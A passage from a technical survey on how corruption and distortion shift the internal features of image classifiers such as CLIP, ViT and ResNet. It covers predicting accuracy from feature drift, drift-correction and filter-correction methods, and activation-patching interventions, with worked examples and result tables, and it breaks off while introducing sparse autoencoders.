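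Classes of undistorted images can be fractured too. Kotyan and colleagues also tested a set that combines ImageNet classes into 16 broader categories. ResNet-50 fractured the bicycles and the dogs, with mean $k^*$ values of 0.15 and 0.14, but classified 97.5% and 95% of them correctly. The breadth of the dog category is a likely cause of its fracturing, since ImageNet training teaches a network to separate breeds.

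### Breaking up or drawing together

Bao and colleagues found that corruption draws CLIP's embeddings of all classes together, the variance collapse described earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that classes break up without mixing, but the two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the disagreement.

Architecture probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies include a ViT-B/16. Training is a more plausible explanation, since the transformer in *HOLE* was trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images, whereas CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, the *HOLE* transformer had an accuracy of 68.3%, while *BATCLIP* (2024) reports 37.9% for a CLIP with the same architecture. Perhaps classes break up under moderate damage and merge only when the damage is worse.

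Another experiment in *HOLE* suggests that training is not the whole explanation. It used the same trained transformer, layer and distance, but with salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 10% of the pixels black or white. Most classes merged early into a few large clusters. Accuracy was 62.0%, not far below the 68.3% at which the classes had supposedly broken up without merging. Milder Gaussian noise, which left accuracy at 91.5%, also made classes merge sooner than on clean images. These observations come from diagrams of the whole sequence of mergers, without purity scores, so they are less precise than the table, but they show that the same network can appear either to merge classes or to break them up.

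The choice of layer does not explain the conflict either, since both lines of research examine the end of the image encoder. Nor does the choice of distance. For embeddings of length 1 and equally common classes, the total variance in Bao and colleagues' analysis is exactly the average cosine distance between pairs of images, and *HOLE* also uses cosine distance. (In Kotyan and colleagues' tests on clean images, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance changed the number of clustered classes only from 9 to 12.)

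That leaves the scale of observation. Variance measures distances in fixed units, so it falls when all the embeddings move closer together. *HOLE* instead chooses a threshold for the embeddings it is given, using the true labels. It looks for the highest value of

$$Q = 0.7\,P_{\text{global}} + 0.3\,P_{\text{class}}$$

If a distortion halved every distance, the chosen threshold would also halve and the clusters would stay the same. The score also penalises merging classes more than breaking them up. With ten classes of 20 images, leaving every image on its own scores 0.715. The method would select this over merging the classes in pairs into five clusters, which scores only 0.65 because global purity is 0.5 and per-class purity is 1.

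Six points on a line show how both descriptions can fit the same embeddings. Clean inputs of class A lie at −6, −5 and −4, and those of class B at 4, 5 and 6. A distortion moves A to −2, −1.2 and −0.4, and B to 0.4, 1.2 and 2. The between-class variance falls from 25 to 1.44 and the within-class variance from 0.67 to 0.43, which is a variance collapse. Neighbouring points are now 0.8 apart both within and between the classes.

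| | Clean, threshold 1 | Distorted, threshold 1 | Distorted, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Global purity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Per-class purity | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Score $Q$ | 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The distorted classes merge at the clustering threshold that suits the clean inputs, and split into smaller clusters that each contain only one class at the threshold that scores best for the distorted inputs. A head with its boundary at zero classifies all six correctly in both cases.

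CLIP's embeddings contract enough for the threshold to matter this much. If all pairs of embeddings were equally far apart, the uniformity losses that Adachi and colleagues report would correspond to a cosine distance of about 0.33 for clean ImageNet images and 0.08 under Gaussian noise at severity 5. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would then separate typical clean images but group typical noisy ones together. In Bao and colleagues' model of CLIP, all the embeddings can draw together while each class becomes more spread out relative to the gaps between classes. This happens in the numerical example given earlier, where the between-class variance falls much further than the within-class variance.

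Scale is therefore the best-supported explanation, but neither group applied the other's measure to its own embeddings. A decisive experiment would run CLIP and the fine-tuned transformer on the same CIFAR-10-C images and compute the variances, $k^*$ and the clusters for both. It would set two thresholds on clean images, then keep one fixed and scale the other with the average distance between images, ignoring the labels. If scale is the explanation, both networks' classes should merge at the fixed threshold and break up at the relative one. If training is the explanation, the two networks should differ even at the same kind of threshold.

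Such an experiment would need the same sample size throughout, because the number of clusters depends on it. In one test in *HOLE*, the number of clusters rose from 23 with 250 clean images to 138 with 500, although accuracy was the same. The experiment should also count isolated images separately from larger fragments, so that high purity can't come mainly from single-image clusters.

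## Predicting accuracy from the size of the shift

The pictures a classifier is used on usually have no labels, so nobody can count its mistakes. Its activations are still available, and if the size of a feature shift predicted the loss of accuracy, measuring the shift could replace labelling. Several groups have found strong correlations between shift and error across whole test sets. These correlations are less reliable for new kinds of pictures, and they can't be used to identify which individual pictures the network gets wrong.

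### Fitting a line from distance to accuracy

Deng and Zheng named the task automatic model evaluation. Their basic procedure is as follows:

1. Take labelled pictures that the network did not train on, and make many distorted copies of the whole set, each with a different distortion.
2. For each copy, compute the network's accuracy and the Fréchet distance between the copy's features and those of the training set.
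3. Fit a regression line that gives accuracy as a function of distance.
4. Compute the distance for a new, unlabelled set and read the predicted accuracy off the line.

If three distorted copies lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the network's accuracy on them is 80%, 70% and 60%, the line is $90 - 10d$, where $d$ is the distance. The predicted accuracy on a new set at distance 2.5 is then 65%. This prediction applies to the whole set and doesn't identify which pictures the network misclassifies.

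Deng and Zheng tried this with a small network for MNIST digits and a ResNet-50 for 12 classes of everyday objects from COCO, a large collection of photographs. They made 3,000 distorted copies of the digit set and 1,600 of the object set by replacing the backgrounds and then applying three of six changes, such as rotation and altered brightness. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both networks. (It would be −1 if every increase in distance came with a decrease in accuracy.)

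They then predicted accuracy on five real datasets. The table compares the line with two alternatives. One is a small neural network that receives the means and a summary of the covariances as well as the distance. The other counts the predictions with confidence above 70%.

| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Line (%) | Neural network (%) | Confidence count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
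| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The line's predictions were least accurate on USPS and Caltech, where they were about 14 points too low. Deng and Zheng attribute the Caltech result to its plain backgrounds, which differ greatly from those in COCO but make the objects easier to recognise. Caltech therefore had a very large distance and the highest accuracy of the five. The distance measures how far the features are from the training features, and it can be large whether the change makes the task harder or easier.

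The confidence count was the best method on the three photograph sets and the worst on the digits. Its error also depends on the threshold, and there is no way to choose the right threshold without labels. With a threshold of 90%, its typical error on the photographs rose from 1.5 to 7.0 points.

### One line for each kind of corruption

Schneider and colleagues fitted similar lines for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, using the distance between clean and corrupted channel statistics, averaged over the layers. The benchmark has 15 main corruptions in four families, plus one extra corruption per family. For each family, they fitted a line to the five severities of the extra corruption and used it to predict the error on the other corruptions.

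| Family | Fitted line for error (%) | Mean deviation on the fitted corruption (points) | Mean deviation on the others (points) | Mean error on the others, predicted (%) | Mean error on the others, true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $24.7d + 1.7$ | 0.7 | 5.8 | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| Blur | $37.6d - 0.7$ | 3.2 | 11.0 | 54.5 | 64.9 |
| Weather | $25.8d + 6.3$ | 5.5 | 11.2 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| Digital | $37.2d + 6.4$ | 0.6 | 7.0 | 52.0 | 54.4 |

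Schneider and colleagues put the method's error at 1 to 2 points within a corruption and 5 to 15 points across a category. Only the larger figure measures prediction error, because the smaller one measures how closely the line fits the same five points used to determine it. That figure would be small even if the line were useless elsewhere.

The lines also differ between families. At a distance of 1.5, the noise line gives an error of 39% and the digital line gives 62%, so the distance is of limited use unless one knows the kind of corruption. All four lines underestimated the average error on the other corruptions, by 2 to 11 points. With only four lines this may be chance, but in practice underestimating the error is more dangerous than overestimating it.

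### Confidence and class separation as alternatives

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested distances on the harder problem of predicting accuracy under natural changes from regressions fitted on synthetic distortions. The natural changes included sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set. The networks ranged from AlexNet to ResNet-152. They measured shift with the Fréchet distance, the maximum mean discrepancy and the success of a domain discriminator.

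These distances carried useful information about unfamiliar synthetic distortions but did not reliably predict accuracy on the natural changes. There, the network's average confidence, with no regression at all, was the better predictor. Better still was the difference of confidences. If $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the network gives its chosen class, this difference is

$$\mathrm{DoC} = \overline{\hat p(x)}_{\text{clean}} - \overline{\hat p(x)}_{\text{new}}$$

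Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on clean pictures, and its confidence drops to 65% on new ones. Using average confidence alone would give a predicted accuracy of 65%. The difference of confidences is 15 points, and subtracting it from the clean accuracy gives 61%, which corrects for the network's 4 points of overconfidence on clean pictures. Guillory and colleagues report that using this difference in a regression cut the prediction error on natural changes by nearly half.

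Confidence-based prediction may work partly because confidence depends only on the logits and so ignores movement parallel to the decision boundaries. The four-point example shows this advantage and its limits. Confidence on the clean inputs in that example is 95.3%.

| | Upward shift | Sideways shift | Shrinkage | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy (points) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
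| Squared Fréchet distance | 16 | 16 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Difference of confidences (points) | 0 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 0 |

The Fréchet distance is the same for the harmless upward shift and the sideways shift, whereas the difference of confidences is zero for the upward shift. But the difference of confidences is larger for the harmless shrinkage than for the sideways shift, and neither measure detects the reflection.

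In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023), Xie, Wei and colleagues argued that how well the features separate the classes is a better predictor of accuracy than distance. Some evidence from the earlier sections supports them. In CLIP, between-class variance has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. The neighbour measure $k^*$ also tracks accuracy in Kotyan and colleagues' results, where the correlation between its mean and accuracy is about 0.92 for the unaltered, cropped and rotated pictures. Adding their two adversarial attacks lowers this to 0.71, because an attack can move pictures into the wrong class without scattering them.

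Both correlations use the true labels. For an unlabelled set, separation has to be measured using the predicted classes, which become less accurate when the estimate matters most. Good separation also doesn't guarantee that each class is on its own side of the boundary, as the reflection shows.

### Severity as a common cause

Stronger corruption usually increases both the feature shift and the error, so the two would correlate across severities even if the shift caused none of the errors. Schneider and colleagues found that their distances also correlated with the errors that remained after the network had re-estimated its statistics. Re-estimation removes the differences in mean and variance that the distance measures, so the distance must also reflect something else, and severity is an obvious candidate.

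A partial correlation estimates how strongly shift and error are related once severity is held fixed. If $r_{de}$ is the correlation of shift with error, $r_{ds}$ that of shift with severity and $r_{es}$ that of error with severity, it is

$$r_{de \cdot s} = \frac{r_{de} - r_{ds}\, r_{es}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ds}^2)(1 - r_{es}^2)}}$$

Take invented values of 0.90 for shift and error, 0.80 for shift and severity, and 0.85 for error and severity. Then

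$$r_{de \cdot s} = \frac{0.90 - 0.80 \times 0.85}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.2775}} = \frac{0.22}{0.316} \approx 0.70$$

A substantial relation between shift and error remains here after accounting for severity. If their correlation had been 0.68, the numerator would be zero, and severity could account for the whole correlation, even though 0.68 may look strong.

This confound matters less to someone who only wants a prediction. If a camera gradually fogs up, both the shift and the error will increase with the fog, so the shift can predict the error without causing it. The confound matters when someone wants to explain the errors, or to apply the fitted line to a new distortion that may move the features as far without causing as many errors.

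### Drift through a transformer, with severity held fixed

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, checked for this confound. They ran each picture through a frozen ViT-B/16 and averaged the patch tokens, excluding the class token, into one vector before the first of the model's 12 blocks and after each block. These 13 vectors, in order, are the picture's hidden trajectory.

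They measured how far corruption moves this trajectory. Let $a_l(x)$ be the averaged vector at position $l$, and let bars denote averages over all pictures. The relative drift at that position, a version of relative displacement, and its average over the trajectory are

$$\delta_l = \frac{\overline{\|a_l(x') - a_l(x)\|}}{\overline{\|a_l(x)\|}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{l=0}^{12} \delta_l$$

Each benchmark has 15 corruptions at five severities, which gives 75 values of $D$ to compare with 75 error rates. Sabour and colleagues controlled for severity by subtracting the average drift and average error at each severity, then correlated the residuals.

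| | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per condition | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Correlation of drift and error | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Range within single severities | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation after removing severity averages | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval for that correlation | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.77 |

The researchers computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole corruptions, because the five severities of one corruption are not independent. Even the lower limits are above zero, so the fact that shift and error both grow with severity cannot fully explain the relation between them. The remaining relation is moderate. Correlations of 0.63 and 0.53 account for about 40% and 28% of the remaining variation in error, respectively.

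The severity grades are also an imperfect control, because corruptions of the same grade can do very different amounts of damage. AlexNet, for example, makes far more errors under impulse noise than under changed brightness. A mild corruption such as brightness may produce both less drift and fewer errors than others of the same grade, which could partly explain the correlation of 0.63. A stricter test would also control for an unrelated network's error on the same pictures.

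This drift is useful as evidence about how feature movement relates to error. It can't be used directly to estimate accuracy in deployment, because measuring it requires the clean version of every picture.

### Does correcting the drift restore accuracy?

Sabour and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift. Their method, Drift-TTA, adds small trainable corrections to the layers of a frozen network. Training adjusts these corrections to bring the activations of a corrupted picture closer to those of its clean original. A source-free version, which needs no clean pictures, corrupts an already corrupted picture further and learns to undo the extra damage.

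For each test corruption, the researchers trained the corrections on the other 14 corruptions. The table gives average accuracy at severity 5, alongside that of the best earlier method in their comparison.

| Benchmark | Network | Unadapted (%) | Drift-TTA, source-free (%) | Drift-TTA, clean targets (%) | Best earlier method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ViT-Tiny | 76.5 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
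| CIFAR-10-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.2 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/16 | 61.6 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 48.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-B/16 | 55.5 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 25.7 | 31.9 | 31.5 | 31.9 |

Average accuracy rose in every case, but accuracy on some corruptions fell. On ImageNet-C, the version with clean targets lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on foggy pictures from 65.7% to 63.6%. On CIFAR-100-C, the source-free version lowered accuracy under impulse noise from 54.1% to 45.3%. All results come from a single training run.

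These gains do not establish that the drift caused the errors. The training objective also makes the corrupted image's logits match those of the clean one, which could improve accuracy even if the trajectory didn't matter. The CIFAR-100-C figures include a further step that adjusts the strength of each correction at test time to make predictions more confident. Leaving out one corruption also keeps similar ones in the training data, so the corrections for Gaussian noise, for example, were trained on shot and impulse noise.

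Better accuracy did not always bring better calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between the two across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, weighted by bin size. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, the corrections trained with clean targets raised ECE from 11.5 to 17.8 points, or to 13.0 with the adjustment at test time.

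### From test sets to single pictures

The size of the shift can correlate strongly with error rate across test sets without helping to predict which pictures within a set the network will misclassify. Suppose the features of every foggy picture move between 1 and 2 units, and the network misclassifies 10% of these pictures regardless of how far their features moved. The features of every noisy picture move between 3 and 4 units, and the network misclassifies 40% of those, again regardless of distance.

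Sabour and colleagues computed two quantities for individual pictures. One is the average length of the steps along a trajectory divided by the distance between its ends, and the other is the equivalent ratio for angles. As corruption grew more severe, the values moved further from those for clean pictures, and Drift-TTA moved them back. The idea came from research on language models, where similar quantities separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Sabour and colleagues used them to separate clean pictures from corrupted ones, so their results show that corruption changes individual trajectories, but not that the pictures with the most unusual trajectories are the misclassified ones.

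For each combination of corruption and severity, Lehmann and colleagues ranked individual satellite and aerial images by how far their embeddings had moved and by how confident the classifier was. The average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.07 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and −0.17 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Images whose embeddings moved further tended to get less confident answers, but the tendency was weak in both groups of encoders.

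Overall, 9.9% of images had both an above-median displacement and a confident wrong answer. The share was 14% in the satellite and aerial group and 6% in the other group. The median is taken within each condition, so half the images count as having moved far even under mild corruption. The 9.9% is not evidence that a large displacement makes a confident error more likely, because confident errors could be equally common among images that moved less. In that case, about 20% of all images would get a confident wrong answer.

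When Lehmann and colleagues discarded the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, the gain in accuracy shrank to nothing as the distortion became more severe. For the most overconfident encoders, accuracy on the remaining images was slightly lower than on the full set.

The same results suggest that the difference of confidences can underestimate a loss of accuracy. Under synthetic cloud at severity 3, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The average calibration error was about 35 points, nearly all of it overconfidence, so average confidence must have been close to 69%, compared with about 84% on clean images. Confidence fell by roughly 15 points while accuracy fell by 50, so without a regression the difference of confidences would have missed most of the loss. A regression could learn a steeper slope, but one slope would not suit every encoder, because the calibration error at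 this severity ranged from 9 points for one encoder to 65 for another.

### When similar geometry accompanies worse calibration

Within each encoder, CKA between clean and corrupted embeddings fell as severity rose. Lehmann and colleagues also compared 15 encoders by ranking them on CKA and on how much corruption had increased their calibration error. In all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, encoders with higher CKA tended to have larger rather than smaller increases in calibration error. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. The 15 results are not independent, because the same encoders appear in every combination.

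The CKA of Clay, an encoder pretrained on satellite and aerial images, stayed above 0.8 even under the heaviest cloud, where its calibration error was 73 points. If that error was overconfidence, as it was for almost every encoder, Clay's accuracy was at most 27%. Panopticon was an exception. Its average CKA was also high, at 0.79, but only 3% of its images had both large displacements and confidently wrong answers, the lowest share of any encoder.

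Each classification head is fixed, so an embedding that did not move under corruption would get the same answer as before. When accuracy falls from 84% to 34%, the embeddings of at least half the images must therefore have crossed a decision boundary, whatever the CKA. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that some encoders keep their embeddings stable under corruption, so the classifier's confidence does not drop, but this can only be part of the explanation.

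A shift that all images share would explain both observations. In the four-point example, adding (8, 0) to every embedding moves class A to (11, ±1) and class B to (5, ±1), so the head assigns all four points to A. Accuracy is 50%, CKA is still 1, and the head is 99.3% confident in each wrong answer. Average confidence rises from 95.3% to 99.7%, so the difference of confidences would predict an improvement. Subtracting the shared component from the encoders' embeddings would test this explanation.

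### When a small shift is no evidence of safety

If an embedding moves less than the distance to its nearest decision boundary, the predicted class cannot change, but checking this requires the clean copy of each picture. A small average displacement over many pictures doesn't guarantee that every prediction stays the same. If 95% of embeddings move by 0.5 units and 5% move by 10, the average displacement is just under 1, but the network may misclassify all of the 5% even if every boundary is 3 units away.

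The guarantee also doesn't hold for earlier layers. In the attacks that Islam and colleagues studied, the class token barely changed in the first three layers of a transformer, even though the final prediction was wrong.

An unchanged answer can also be wrong. A network that gave every picture the same embedding would have no feature shift under any distortion, and its accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes would be 0.1%. More realistically, a network that misclassifies a clean picture will usually misclassify the distorted version too if the embedding hardly moves. If a crop has removed the labelled object, an embedding that doesn't change may reflect the background rather than the object.

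For a whole test set, labelling a small random sample is often a better check than any of these measures. The standard error of the estimated accuracy is at most 5 points with 100 labelled pictures and at most 2.5 with 400. Predictions from Schneider and colleagues' lines were off by 6 to 11 points on average for new corruptions in the same family. Unlike those lines, a random sample gives an unbiased estimate whatever the distortion, and labelling it also reveals some of the pictures the network got wrong.

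## Which features carry the damage, and whether they cause the error

Measuring a shift shows how far a feature moved, but not whether the movement caused an error. In the four-point example, the upward shift changes only the second coordinate, which the head does not use. That coordinate would rank first by displacement, yet restoring its clean value would not change any answer. To find out which features cause an error, researchers have to change the features directly and check whether the answer changes.

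### What each intervention can show

| Intervention | Procedure | What a change in accuracy shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Set the feature to zero | The network uses the feature | Whether the distortion damaged it |
| Restoration | Put its clean value into the run on the distorted input | Undoing this change is enough to repair some answers | Whether this change alone would have caused the errors |
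| Insertion | Put its distorted value into the run on the clean input | This change alone is enough to cause some errors | Whether undoing it would repair the distorted run |
| Correction | Adjust the feature without using the clean copy | The distorted features still hold usable information | Whether the adjustment recovered the clean value or found another route |

Restoration and insertion can give conflicting results. Suppose the margin on a clean picture is 3, and a distortion changes two features, each of which lowers the margin by 2, so the margin falls to −1. Restoring either feature brings it back to 1, so each seems to account for the whole error. But inserting either distorted value into the clean run leaves the margin at 1, so neither seems to cause the error. If the distortion changes three such features, the margin falls to −3, and restoring any one of them raises it only to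 −1. A researcher who restored features one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although restoring any two would correct the answer.

If each layer receives input only from the one before it, restoring every activation in one layer makes all the later layers identical to those in the clean run. The network then gives the clean answer whichever layer is restored, so researchers have to restore only part of each layer to compare them.

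Of these interventions, only corrections would work in practice, where no clean copy exists. Re-centring is a simple correction, and its modest gains show that the shared shift causes some errors.

### Restoring and correcting filters

Borkar and Karam used restoration in 2017 to find out whether a few filters cause most of the loss under blur and noise. They studied AlexNet on ImageNet and a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-100. For each filter, they did the following:

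1. Run the network on distorted pictures and record its accuracy.
2. Run it again with this filter's output replaced by its output for the clean versions of the same pictures.
3. Take the gain in accuracy as the filter's *correction priority*.

Researchers now call this kind of swap "activation patching". Borkar and Karam computed the priorities on 1,000 pictures for the CIFAR-100 network and 5,000 for AlexNet, then ranked the filters.

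In the CIFAR-100 network, restoring the top quarter of the first layer's 96 filters recovered a large part of the lost accuracy. AlexNet needed a larger share, and under blur its accuracy improved unusually fast when the share of restored first-layer filters rose from 50% to 75%. Borkar and Karam suggest that many of the top-ranked filters are highly correlated, so restoring them together adds little. Ranking filters by testing each one alone cannot reveal this overlap.

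In AlexNet's first layer, the filters most affected by blur mainly detect edges at particular angles and ignore colour. Those most affected by noise include both edge detectors and filters for patches of particular colours. This makes sense because blur removes sharp edges but leaves broad areas of colour nearly intact, whereas noise damages both.

When Borkar and Karam restored the same share of filters in one layer at a time, accuracy improved most for the first layer of the CIFAR-100 network and the second layer of AlexNet. The improvement shrank with depth, which they took to mean that deep filters are all about equally affected by the distortion. The number of remaining layers could also contribute, since an early layer is followed by many layers that can compensate for the filters left distorted, while the last convolutional layer is followed by few.

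DeepCorrect, their method for practical use, corrects the outputs of the top-ranked filters instead of restoring them. It attaches small trainable networks, called correction units, to these filters and leaves all the original weights unchanged. In AlexNet, the units covered 776 of the 1,376 convolutional filters. They raised accuracy from 2.6% to 43.3% at the strongest blur and from 0.9% to 41.4% at the strongest noise, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy in both cases. Retraining the whole network on distorted pictures gave 34.9% and 39.4%, although it adjusted about 20 times as many weights.

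The table shows how the gain in the CIFAR-100 network depended on the number of corrected layers, with units on half the filters in each. Figures are accuracies at the strongest distortion. The original network scored 70.3% on clean pictures.

| Distortion | No correction (%) | Layer 1 (%) | Layers 1–3 (%) | Layers 1–6 (%) | Whole network retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 2.9 | 24.7 | 40.1 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
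| Noise | 5.7 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Under noise, correcting the first layer achieved nearly as much as the larger corrections did, but under blur it achieved only about half as much. The deeper layers must have had some usable information about the blurred objects that the first layer's units did not bring out.

Borkar and Karam also found that accuracy depended on which filters received the units, as well as on the extra capacity the units added. When they placed units on 6, 12, 24 or 48 first-layer filters, the top-ranked filters gave higher accuracy than the average of ten random selections. Units on the 48 lowest-ranked filters did much worse than units on the 48 highest-ranked, even though both versions added the same number of weights.

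Ranking all the filters in the CIFAR-100 network together, instead of taking the top half of each layer, raised average accuracy under blur only from 60.2% to 60.3%. The joint ranking selected 33 of the 96 filters in the first layer and 75 of the 96 in the third, which fits the finding that restoring just a few first-layer filters helps a great deal.

The correction units may have produced these gains without recovering the clean features. They learned by reducing classification errors, so they could have produced any activations that led to the right class. For noise, repairing the images before they entered the network worked almost as well. AlexNet averaged 50.3% accuracy on images cleaned with BM3D, a standard denoising program, and 50.9% with the correction units.

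### Removing the less stable channels

Removing units can also help explain a single error. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) present AEVis, a tool that searches for the smallest set of units that can preserve a network's prediction without the others. They compared these sets for a normal panda picture, an attacked copy that the network classified as a monkey, and a normal monkey picture. They traced the error to a group of units that failed to detect the outline of the panda's ear and to a false detection of a monkey's face.

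This is a plausible account of one picture, but Cao and colleagues note that the smallest set need not be unique, because several units can have similar functions. They therefore favour sets in which the normal and the attacked picture share feature maps. A more direct test would be to restore the clean activations of the ear units. If those units cause the error, the classifier should then answer "panda" again.

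Yang and colleagues tested whether stable features in general protect a network against corruption. They ranked the first-stage channels of a trained ResNet-18 by the same ratio of feature change to pixel change as in their layer-wise count, then set either the more stable or the less stable half to zero. For each version, they trained a new linear head on clean pictures and measured the *robustness gap*, accuracy on clean pictures minus accuracy on corrupted ones. They repeated this with heads at several depths.

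The gap was smaller with the stable half at every depth and for all 15 corruptions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network's robustness depends on how common its stable features are.

However, the stable channels may carry different information. A channel that always outputs zero is perfectly stable but useless, and a head that received only such channels would guess, so its gap would be zero. Now suppose the stable half gives 40% accuracy on clean pictures and 25% on corrupted ones, while the other half gives 60% and 35%. The stable half has the smaller gap, 15 points against 25, but it is less accurate on both kinds of picture.

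In another experiment, the same group showed that this can happen in practice. They varied the share of first-stage filters that their training method, Suppress and Diversify, keeps as the most stable. The gaps in the table are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Share of filters kept | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2 | 32.9 | 36.3 |
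| 50% | 69.1 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| 30% | 68.4 | 35.3 | 33.1 |
| 15% | 66.0 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 28.2 | 30.8 |

The gap shrank steadily as the network kept fewer filters. It was smallest when the network kept only 5% of them, but accuracy on corrupted pictures was then almost 5 points lower than after ordinary training. A small gap alone is therefore weak evidence that the stable channels protect the network.

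The same table also contains better evidence for Yang and colleagues' view. Keeping 15% to 50% of the filters raised accuracy on the corrupted pictures by 1.4 to 2.5 points. When the group selected filters by the absolute size of their change instead of by CKA, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 36.8%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to 67.4%. Stable filters evidently help under corruption but lack some information useful for clean pictures, a trade-off Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

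Two additions to the removal test would help to separate these effects. The first is to report each half's accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures separately. The second is to compare the stable half with random halves that are equally accurate on clean pictures. If the stable half still did better on corrupted pictures, its stability would be the likely reason.

### Contributions that cancel

A channel's effect on the answer depends on the head's weights as well as on how far the channel moves. In the embedding, this effect is exact. If a distortion changes channel $k$ by $\Delta_k$, the true class's lead over a rival $c$ changes by

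$$\sum_k t_k, \qquad t_k = (w_{y,k} - w_{c,k})\,\Delta_k$$

Restoring channel $k$ would reverse exactly $t_k$, so the experiment is unnecessary. The sign of $t_k$ depends on the rival class, so it makes sense to call a channel harmful only if the classes are named. Suppose a channel rises by 2 on a picture of a cat, and its weights are 1 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The rise reduces the cat's lead over the dog by 4 but increases its lead over the fox by 2.

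Contributions with opposite signs cancel, so large changes in many channels can have a small total effect. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a preprint by a single author, measures this with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_k t_k\right)^2}{\sum_k t_k^2}$$

If the signs are random, $R$ averages 1. A value below 1 means that the contributions cancel, and a value above 1 means that they reinforce one another. For example, contributions of 3 and 2 give $25/13 = 1.92$, while contributions of 3 and −2 give $1/13 = 0.08$.

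The main vision experiment used the ResNet-18 that identifies pet breeds. It altered either the animal or the background in 444 pictures and measured the change in the logit of the class the network had chosen for the clean picture. The analysis divided the final layer's 512 channels into those with positive and those with negative weights for that class.

With these two groups, $R$ averaged 1.09 for changes to the animal and 0.91 for changes to the background. The background effect is small, and 178 of the 444 pictures showed no cancellation. But splitting the same channels at random into two groups of the same sizes raised $R$ by 0.79 on average, so the cancellation depends on the head's learned weights.

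The result also depends on whether channels are grouped or counted separately. With all 512 channels counted separately, $R$ for the background was 9.26, which indicates strong reinforcement. The grouped and separate values can both be correct. For example, if one group's channels contribute 1, 1, 1 and 1 and the other group's single channel contributes −1, the group totals are 4 and −1. The ratio is then $3^2/(4^2 + 1^2) = 9/17 = 0.53$ for the two groups but $3^2/5 = 1.8$ for the five channels, so the groups partly cancel while the channels reinforce.

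This network responds more to background edits under the strongest blur, even though their effects cancel more completely. The net response, measured in squared units, rose from 0.00351 to 0.00559, while the two-group ratio fell from 0.906 to 0.619. Both can happen if the separate contributions grow enough. For example, contributions of 3 and −1 give a net effect of 2 and a ratio of 0.4, while contributions of 7 and −4 give a net effect of 3 and a ratio of 0.14.

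The experiment does not establish that the stronger response to the background caused the errors under blur. It measured responses to background edits in blurred pictures, but did not divide the displacement caused by the blur itself into separate contributions. Strong noise weakened the response to the background, so a stronger response is not a general effect of distortion.

The preprint tests cancellation more directly in a ViT-B/16 by editing the backgrounds of otherwise undistorted pictures. Groups of units were selected on one set of pictures, and their response to the edits was then weakened by 10% on 264 new ones. If a group opposes the rest of the network, weakening its response should increase the effect of an edit. For one group of 384 units, the effect on one class margin grew by 0.00019 logits, while the effect on another margin shrank by 0.00011. A second group showed the reverse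 pattern. These differences are far too small to change many answers, but the intervention confirms that the same units can oppose a change for one pair of classes and promote it for another.

### Sparse autoencoders under distortion

One channel may respond to several unrelated things, and one visual property may be spread over many channels. A sparse autoencoder looks for more meaningful directions. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

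$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one direction in this input. Here $\phi$ replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

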